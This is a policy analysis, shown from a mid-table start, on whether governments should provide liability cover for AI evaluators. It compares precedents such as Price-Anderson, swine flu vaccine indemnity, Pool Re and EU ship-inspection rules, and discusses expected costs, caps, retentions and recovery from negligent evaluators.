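| Owners of American nuclear reactors | Insurers couldn't cover a very large accident | Ten years from 1957 | An industry pool took over the government's share, but Congress kept renewing the law |
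| American commercial launch companies | Losses could be very large, and foreign rivals had government backing | A fixed date, set in 1988 | Congress repeatedly postponed it |
| American community health centres | Malpractice premiums used up public grants | A trial in the 1990s | Congress made the cover permanent |

The nuclear law, the Price-Anderson Act, required reactor owners to buy private insurance and had the government indemnify them for a further amount. It also limited total liability for an accident. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool, to which the owners of all the reactors would have to contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. As more reactors opened, the pool grew until commercial reactors no longer needed the government's indemnity.

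Nuclear power is the clearest example of an industry taking over a public liability, but the government's help didn't end completely. The limit on total liability remains, and critics regard it as a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for the risk of losses above it. The value of that subsidy depends on the chance of a catastrophic accident, which nobody can measure well. Contractors at the government's own nuclear sites also kept their indemnities. In 1993 the government's liability for nuclear work by Department of Energy contractors could reach about $7 billion, according to the Department of Defense. GAO urged the Department of Energy to adopt EPA's principles for the contractors' other clean-up work. GAO's *DOE Management* (1993) records that the Department of Energy began requiring contractors to use commercial insurance whenever it was available at a reasonable cost.

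Pooling liability works for reactor owners because there are many of them and they have valuable assets. Thirty AI evaluators would each have to pay about $1.3 million to cover a $40 million claim, which could bankrupt several of them. Five large AI developers could cover it by paying $8 million each. If the nuclear precedent applies to AI, it supports transferring liability from the government to developers rather than to evaluators.

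American space launch companies have to buy insurance up to the largest loss that the regulator considers reasonably likely. The government has agreed to cover claims above that amount, up to a ceiling, if Congress provides the money. The United Kingdom limits what each launch operator can owe and covers claims above that limit, with no cap on the government's share. In both countries, private insurers can still cover the smaller, more predictable losses, so public cover doesn't have to take away their business.

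The reasons for covering launches still apply. A rocket could hit a city, and a country that withdrew its cover might lose business to one that kept it. A similar argument about losing business could arise in AI if evaluators moved to whichever country offered to carry their liability. Otherwise the two cases are alike only to a limited extent, because a launch company, unlike an evaluator, creates most of the danger it needs cover for.

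Health centres also differ from evaluators. They treat people in poor and underserved areas with the help of federal grants. They could buy malpractice insurance, but the premiums took money away from patient care. Injured patients now sue the United States instead of the centres. Because the government was already paying for many of the premiums through its grants, it could save money by taking on the claims directly. That reason for cover remains after the insurance market matures. It would apply to AI evaluators funded mainly by public grants, but not to those funded by donations or payments from developers.

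### What made cover end or persist

An end date alone had little effect on whether cover ended. New Jersey's cover expired on schedule, while Congress repeatedly extended the cover for launches. Officials withdrew EPA's cover even though it had no end date. The reason for the cover mattered more. Superfund indemnities were supposed to keep contractors in the programme, and officials could see that contractors would stay without them. The reasons for covering launch companies and health centres would be just as strong ten years later.

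Public cover for AI evaluators could belong to either group. It has a natural end if it is meant to help new firms until insurers understand their work, but not if it is meant to protect evaluators from a catastrophe too large for any insurer. Thurnherr and colleagues want it to make entry less risky, which suggests the first purpose, but a single uncapped indemnity would serve both. If insurers began to offer $10 million policies, evaluators could truthfully say that they still had no other protection against a $1 billion claim.

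Whether temporary cover ends also depends on who bears the cost of continuing it. EPA's indemnities put its clean-up funds at risk, and the law required an outside auditor to examine whether the indemnities were necessary. Even so, EPA took more than three years after that audit to change its rules. Officials have less reason to challenge the firms that benefit from a promise of cover when it has cost nothing so far and puts no particular budget at risk.

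Finally, EPA could test whether cover was needed because it was buying the work. It invited bids without an indemnity and counted the replies. Public bodies could do the same when they hire AI evaluators themselves, as the European AI Office does with METR. They couldn't do it when a developer or donor pays for the tests. A government would then have to withdraw cover from some evaluators to see whether they turned work down, or rely on what evaluators told it. Those accounts may be unreliable, since the Superfund contractors told GAO they were reluctant to work without indemnities when some of them were already doing so.

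## What public cover would cost and which terms would limit the risk

The officials who gave Superfund contractors unlimited indemnities saw almost no claims in the first few years. A government that covered AI evaluators would probably also see almost none at first, and might wrongly conclude that the cover was free. Before promising cover, it needs to know the average cost and how much it could lose in a very bad year.

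### Expected cost and worst-case cost

In the earlier insurance example, each evaluator's expected loss from $40 million claims was between zero and $1.2 million a year. Covering twenty evaluators for four years would therefore cost between zero and $96 million on average. If the government paid at most $5 million per claim, the top of that range would fall to $12 million.

A finance ministry could afford either sum. But the calculation assumes that every claim is the same size, and an average doesn't show how much the government would owe if many claims arrived at once.

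Suppose a government covers 100 evaluations a year, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a valid claim for £5 million. The expected cost is £5 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, the government pays nothing in about 37% of years and rarely pays for more than four claims.

If all 100 evaluations rely on the same test, and a hidden flaw has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail, the expected annual cost is still £5 million. But the government would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and £500 million in the other. The last case returns to the unrelated claims and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a missed danger leads to a £10 billion disaster. All these figures are invented.

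| Portfolio of 100 evaluations | Expected cost per year | Chance of paying nothing in a year | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated claims | £5 million | 37% | £25 million or more, about once in 290 years |
| One shared test | £5 million | 99% | £500 million, once in 100 years |
| Unrelated claims and a possible disaster | £15 million | 37% | Over £10 billion, once in 1,000 years |

Two-thirds of the expected cost in the last row comes from an event that will probably never happen. If its probability were 1 in 10,000, it would add £1 million a year instead of £10 million. Officials couldn't tell from a few years of claims data which figure was right, so even their estimate of the average annual cost would depend heavily on a guess.

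Real evaluations probably fall between the first two rows. Evaluators use different methods, but several often test the same model, as they did with GPT-5. If they all missed the same dangerous behaviour, several claims could follow.

Late claims make the early figures misleading too. Suppose the government covers 100 evaluations a year for four years, the claims are unrelated, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years after the evaluation. It should expect four claims in total, costing £20 million. But by the end of the fourth year, it should expect to have received fewer than one, and there is a 45% chance that it will have received none. Officials reviewing the scheme then could easily conclude that the cover costs nothing.

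### The 1976 vaccine programme

The United States took on a liability of this kind in 1976, when health officials feared a swine flu pandemic. In April the president approved more than $135 million for a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. GAO later reported that vaccine makers and some states couldn't get liability cover, which threatened the campaign. In August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries and deaths caused by the vaccine. Under this form of public cover, anyone harmed had to claim against the government instead of a private defendant.

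Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December pending an investigation, according to a ruling by the federal judge Feikens. The feared outbreak never came. GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979) counted more than 3,000 claims, seeking about $3.16 billion. That sum was 23 times the campaign's original budget and almost 14 times the manufacturers' $230 million of insurance.

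By mid-December 1978 the government had paid only 11 claims, for about $36,600 in total, and over 85% of the rest were still open. Claimants were asking for about $1 million each on average, while the 11 who had been paid received about $3,300 each. Neither average was a reliable guide to the final cost, because people often claim more than they win and the first cases a government settles may be the small, simple ones. Claims also continued after 1978. *Memorandum, Including Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, in Troutman, concerns a lawsuit filed in November 1980, almost four years after vaccinations ended.

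The vaccination campaign resembled the portfolio with one shared test because it gave a similar product to a great many people within eleven weeks. AI evaluators produce different reports on different systems, so a single error is less likely to affect every report. Vaccinated people also knew whom to sue, but many victims of an AI system would not.

The programme shows that public cover can start quickly when the lack of it is visibly delaying urgent work. Vaccinations began seven weeks after the new law, whereas British cladding assessors waited more than 19 months for their scheme.

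### Does the government already carry the risk?

Some of the largest losses might fall on taxpayers even without public cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave victims without help, or to let a critical industry collapse, after a disaster that no AI developer or insurer could pay for. The government is therefore already insuring developers for free, and developers that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent such a disaster.

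Trout would make this promise explicit and charge for it. Every developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on experts' estimates of how likely various disasters were, so developers could lower it by reducing the risk. The government would spend some of the money on safety research. Trout accepts that an explicit promise can't save the government money if the disaster is human extinction, since no government would be left to pay.

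The UK government's *Guidance for managing government's implicit liabilities* (2025) applies a similar approach to other industries. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain spent £137 billion rescuing banks that it had never formally promised to rescue. Under the guidance, officials should first try to convince companies that the government won't pay. If the state can't avoid the risk, they can turn it into an explicit promise with a cap and a charge. But an explicit promise can also raise expectations that taxpayers will cover more than was promised.

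A government can charge for a financial guarantee, under which it pays if someone else defaults, and still lose money on it. The *Annual Report on the UK Government’s Contingent Liabilities, March 2025* (2025), by the state's corporate finance adviser, UK Government Investments, estimates that fees will cover only 34% of the expected cost of the guarantees that carry them. The figure is 69% without the pandemic loan schemes, which put supporting the economy ahead of recovering losses.

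Terrorism insurance is a more encouraging case. Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by British insurers, pays the government an annual premium for an unlimited guarantee. It has paid £634 million for 13 terrorist events since 1993 without calling on that guarantee (Pool Re, 2026). Its other layers of protection, which start with losses the insurers bear themselves, come to about £13.1 billion. A few dozen AI evaluators couldn't build a buffer anywhere near that size.

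Trout's argument is also about developers, and applying it to evaluators could defeat its purpose. He chose developers because they can prevent the harm most cheaply, and he wants them alone to be liable for it. Evaluators would then owe nothing for these disasters, so they would need no public cover for them.

If both developers and evaluators can be liable, public cover for evaluators may save developers money. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay victims £1 billion, and the law lets the developer recover a fifth of that from a careless evaluator. The developer could recover only £1 million from an evaluator with £1 million and no cover, but if the evaluator had unlimited public cover, taxpayers would pay the developer the full £200 million. The victims would be no better off. A government could prevent this by refusing to cover developers' claims for a share of the damages. If it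 compensates victims itself, it could also keep the right to sue the developer afterwards.

Trout's argument is more convincing when the developer is bankrupt, because the government might well have helped the victims anyway. Even then, an explicit promise saves taxpayers money only if it makes someone more careful, limits what the government eventually pays or brings in fees, and small evaluators can't pay much in fees.

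### What a government must do before promising cover

In Britain, a department would need the Treasury's consent to cover AI evaluators' liability, whatever the amount, because this would be a new kind of commitment. Under HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* (2023), the department would have to estimate the expected cost and a "reasonable worst case", and explain why private insurers couldn't provide the cover. It would also have to consider whether spending the expected cost in another way would achieve more. Parliament would normally get at least 14 sitting days' notice before the commitment took effect.

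British officials should generally treat a 1% chance of losing £100 million the same as a 10% chance of losing £10 million. On that basis, the portfolio with one shared test costs the same as the one with unrelated claims. But departments must also be able to pay for a reasonable worst case, normally from their existing budgets. A £500 million bill would be more than seven times the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, so the Treasury would have to agree to another source of money beforehand.

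Under the framework, a department that plans to give organisations grants to buy insurance should consider indemnifying them instead. This avoids paying the insurer's profit margin but gives up the insurer's checks. In the worked example on moral hazard, those checks were the reason a subsidy cost taxpayers far less than flat public cover.

American agencies face a stricter rule, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided unless another law allows it. An unlimited indemnity breaks this rule as soon as an authorised official signs it, because nobody can know whether the agency will have enough money to pay. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012) applied the rule to government employees who had accepted the standard terms of websites. An official who breaks the rule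 faces disciplinary action. Courts won't enforce the indemnity, so an evaluator that relied on it would have no protection.

An agency can promise to pay claims up to a fixed maximum if it already has the money. To cover twenty evaluators for up to $10 million each, it would have to be able to reserve $200 million, even if it expected to pay only a small fraction of that. It could instead promise to pay from whatever was left in its budget when a claim succeeded. GAO's *U.S. Park Police Indemnification Agreement* (1991) points out that one large claim could then use up the agency's money for the rest of the year, and that there might be nothing left to pay a claim late in the year. GAO advised getting approval from Congress.

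The European Union restricts cheap state guarantees because they can give the companies that receive them an unfair advantage. The European Commission's 2008 rules explain how to calculate a guarantee's minimum price (EUbusiness, *Notice on state aid in the form of Guarantees*, 2008). The Commission is revising the rules, wants to make sure governments charge market prices, and aims to finish by June 2027 (EU Reporter, 2026).

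An indemnity against lawsuits differs from a loan guarantee, so these pricing rules may not apply directly. But a government that gave one testing company free cover and made its competitors buy insurance could face the same objection. It would also struggle to prove that it charged a market price if no private insurer sold a comparable policy. Article 31(9) of the AI Act lets member states take on notified bodies' liability, but it doesn't exempt that help from the state-aid rules.

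### Terms that would limit the risk

A retention keeps some of the evaluator's own money at stake. The UK Treasury recommends this for whoever can best control a risk. But in the worked example, the retention wasn't enough to make the £1 million firm test thoroughly. A developer could also undermine the retention by agreeing to reimburse the evaluator, so the scheme would have to forbid such agreements. If an evaluator couldn't pay its share immediately, the government could pay the victim in full and collect that share from the evaluator in instalments.

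To limit what taxpayers can lose, a cap has to apply to the whole scheme. If a government caps each claim but not the number of claims, the Treasury still counts its maximum exposure as unlimited. An overall cap of £50 million a year would reduce the expected cost of the portfolio with one shared test from £5 million to £500,000, and that of the portfolio with a possible disaster from £15 million to about £5 million.

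Most of that saving is money that victims would not receive. In the year when the shared test failed, a hundred people or companies with claims of £5 million each would have to share £50 million. If the scheme paid claims in the order they arrived, the first ten claimants would be paid in full and the other ninety would get nothing. Paying everyone a tenth of their claim would be fairer, but the scheme would have to wait until it knew how many claims there were. Ministers might also give in to pressure to exceed the cap, since Trout's point that governments are unable to refuse help applies here too.

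Premiums can raise money for claims, and the UK government's *Government as Insurer of Last Resort* (2020) proposed that fees cover at least the expected loss where appropriate. Charging careful evaluators lower premiums also rewards thorough testing, as in the worked example, but only if the government can tell which evaluators are careful.

Trout describes a cruder approach used by the American nuclear programme, which set its indemnity fees by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number. Owners therefore couldn't lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

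Trout instead proposes asking experts how large the risks are and paying them according to their answers. He would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which experts also predict what the others will say. They earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest will earn the most by being honest too.

A government could use similar surveys to rate evaluators' methods, but Trout wants the great majority of respondents to be independent of the organisations that pay the fees. That condition would be hard to meet because only a few hundred people specialise in testing frontier models, and many would be rating their employer or a competitor.

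Accreditation is a simpler check on quality. The government would cover only approved evaluators and could remove those that do careless work. But if approval depends on a long record of good work, it will exclude the newcomers that public cover is supposed to attract. A scheme could accept them provisionally, with a lower cap on their cover until officials had seen some of their work.

The government could also re-check evaluators' reports. GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) suggested that Congress consider taking on all liability for vaccine production if this would save considerable money and officials kept rigorously testing every batch. The government would then cover only vaccines it had tested itself.

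Checking every AI evaluation would be expensive, but a government could check a sample. If it repeated a fifth of them using the £250,000 thorough test from the worked example, the cost would average £50,000 across all evaluations. In that example, a careless evaluation led to £300,000 more damage on average than a careful one, so checking could pay for itself if it made enough firms more careful. The team repeating an evaluation should use a different method where possible. Otherwise it may repeat the first team's mistake and miss the kind of shared flaw that could produce a hundred claims at once.

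To avoid taking customers from private insurers, a scheme could require evaluators to prove that they had tried to buy insurance and failed. EPA had such a rule for Superfund contractors but did not enforce it. Even if officials enforced the rule, an evaluator could easily collect refusals by asking for unreasonably generous cover. The scheme would therefore have to define an adequate policy, for example as one that pays up to $5 million and costs no more than a set share of the evaluator's income.

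Charging a high enough price can also move buyers back to private insurers, with less paperwork. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped selling airlines cover against war and terrorism. The British government set up its own scheme, Troika, and charged commercial premiums. Airlines had little reason to stay once private insurers returned, and the scheme stopped selling policies in late 2002.

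Troika succeeded as temporary cover, but it revived a market that had existed before the attacks. Insurers have much less experience with AI evaluators, so they may take longer to enter the market. The evaluators that most need help also couldn't afford commercial premiums. A government could start with a low price and raise it every year to make private policies more attractive.

A sunset clause needs separate end dates for the work covered and for claims about that work. A government might cover evaluations carried out from 2027 to 2030 and accept claims about them until 2040. If both periods ended in 2030, an evaluator would have no public cover for a mistake made in 2029 and discovered in 2032. Its new private insurer might also refuse to cover work done before the policy began.

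Extending the second date protects evaluators and victims, but someone has to handle the claims after the scheme's original staff have left. The government should name the body that will keep the records and pay the claims. Otherwise, a future minister will have to pay them from a budget meant for something else.

### Who pays when the evaluator was careless

Many schemes refuse to cover gross negligence, meaning very serious carelessness, because taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for reckless work. But this exclusion can leave victims of the worst carelessness with less compensation. If an evaluator has £1 million to pay claims, someone harmed by its slight carelessness would be compensated in full, while someone harmed by its recklessness would get at most £1 million.

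The UK Treasury goes further, advising departments not to indemnify contractors even against ordinary negligence. National Savings & Investments (NS&I), Britain's state-owned savings bank, divides losses among its suppliers in a way that fits this advice. Each supplier is responsible only for the parts of the service it manages, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Savings & Investments* (2025). If a customer suffers a loss and no supplier was at fault, NS&I bears it.

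If a department followed this advice for AI evaluators, it would have little left to cover, since an evaluator generally owes outsiders nothing unless it was negligent. The cover could still pay the legal costs of a careful evaluator sued without good reason, or pay when a contract made the evaluator responsible for a loss that wasn't its fault. Cover this narrow would be cheap, cause little moral hazard, and deal with two of evaluators' main complaints.

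The Treasury's advice allows exceptions, and the British scheme for cladding assessors covered mistakes in their work. But a department that wanted to do the same for AI evaluators would have to justify the exception.

EU law on ship inspection has a way to compensate victims without letting a careless inspector escape responsibility. Countries can authorise private organisations to inspect ships that fly their flag and to issue safety certificates on their behalf. The European Union's *Directive 2009/15/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers cases where a court or arbitrator orders the country's maritime authority to pay for an accident. If the inspector's fault caused some of the harm, the authority can recover money from the inspector:

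| What the inspector did | Kind of harm | What the authority can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence | Injury, death or property damage | Everything it paid for the harm that the inspector caused |
| Ordinary negligence or recklessness | Injury or death | The same, but the country may set a limit of €4 million or more |
| Ordinary negligence or recklessness | Property damage | The same, but the country may set a limit of €2 million or more |

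Suppose an inspector's ordinary negligence causes €40 million of property damage, and a court orders the authority to pay for it. If the country has chosen the lowest permitted limit, the authority recovers €2 million from the inspector and taxpayers pay the other €38 million. If the inspector was grossly negligent, the authority can demand the full €40 million. The victim has a claim against the state in either case, so the degree of fault affects only how the state and the inspector split the cost.

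The directive also requires countries to monitor these organisations at least every two years and allows countries to withdraw an organisation's authorisation. Its preamble encourages countries to give inspectors reasonable legal protection but rules out immunity, which the European Union regards as a privilege only states can have.

A similar rule for AI evaluators would work better if it also required them to buy private insurance up to the limit for ordinary negligence. The limit would make this insurance easier to price, as a legal cap does, and the government could collect from the insurer.

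The right to recover money could still be worth little. An evaluator with £1 million can't repay £40 million. The maritime rule also requires a final decision by a court or arbitrator, so a government that copied it might lose its right to recover anything if it settled quickly with victims. If it waited for a decision, it could spend years in court, as TÜV Rheinland has. An official who had accredited the evaluator might also be reluctant to prove publicly that it had been grossly negligent.

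Ship inspectors also act on the state's behalf, which most AI evaluators don't. The rule would suit an AI security institute that hired a private firm to do part of its testing. When a developer hires the evaluator, victims generally have no claim against the government, so the rule wouldn't apply unless a new law first made the government responsible for compensating them.
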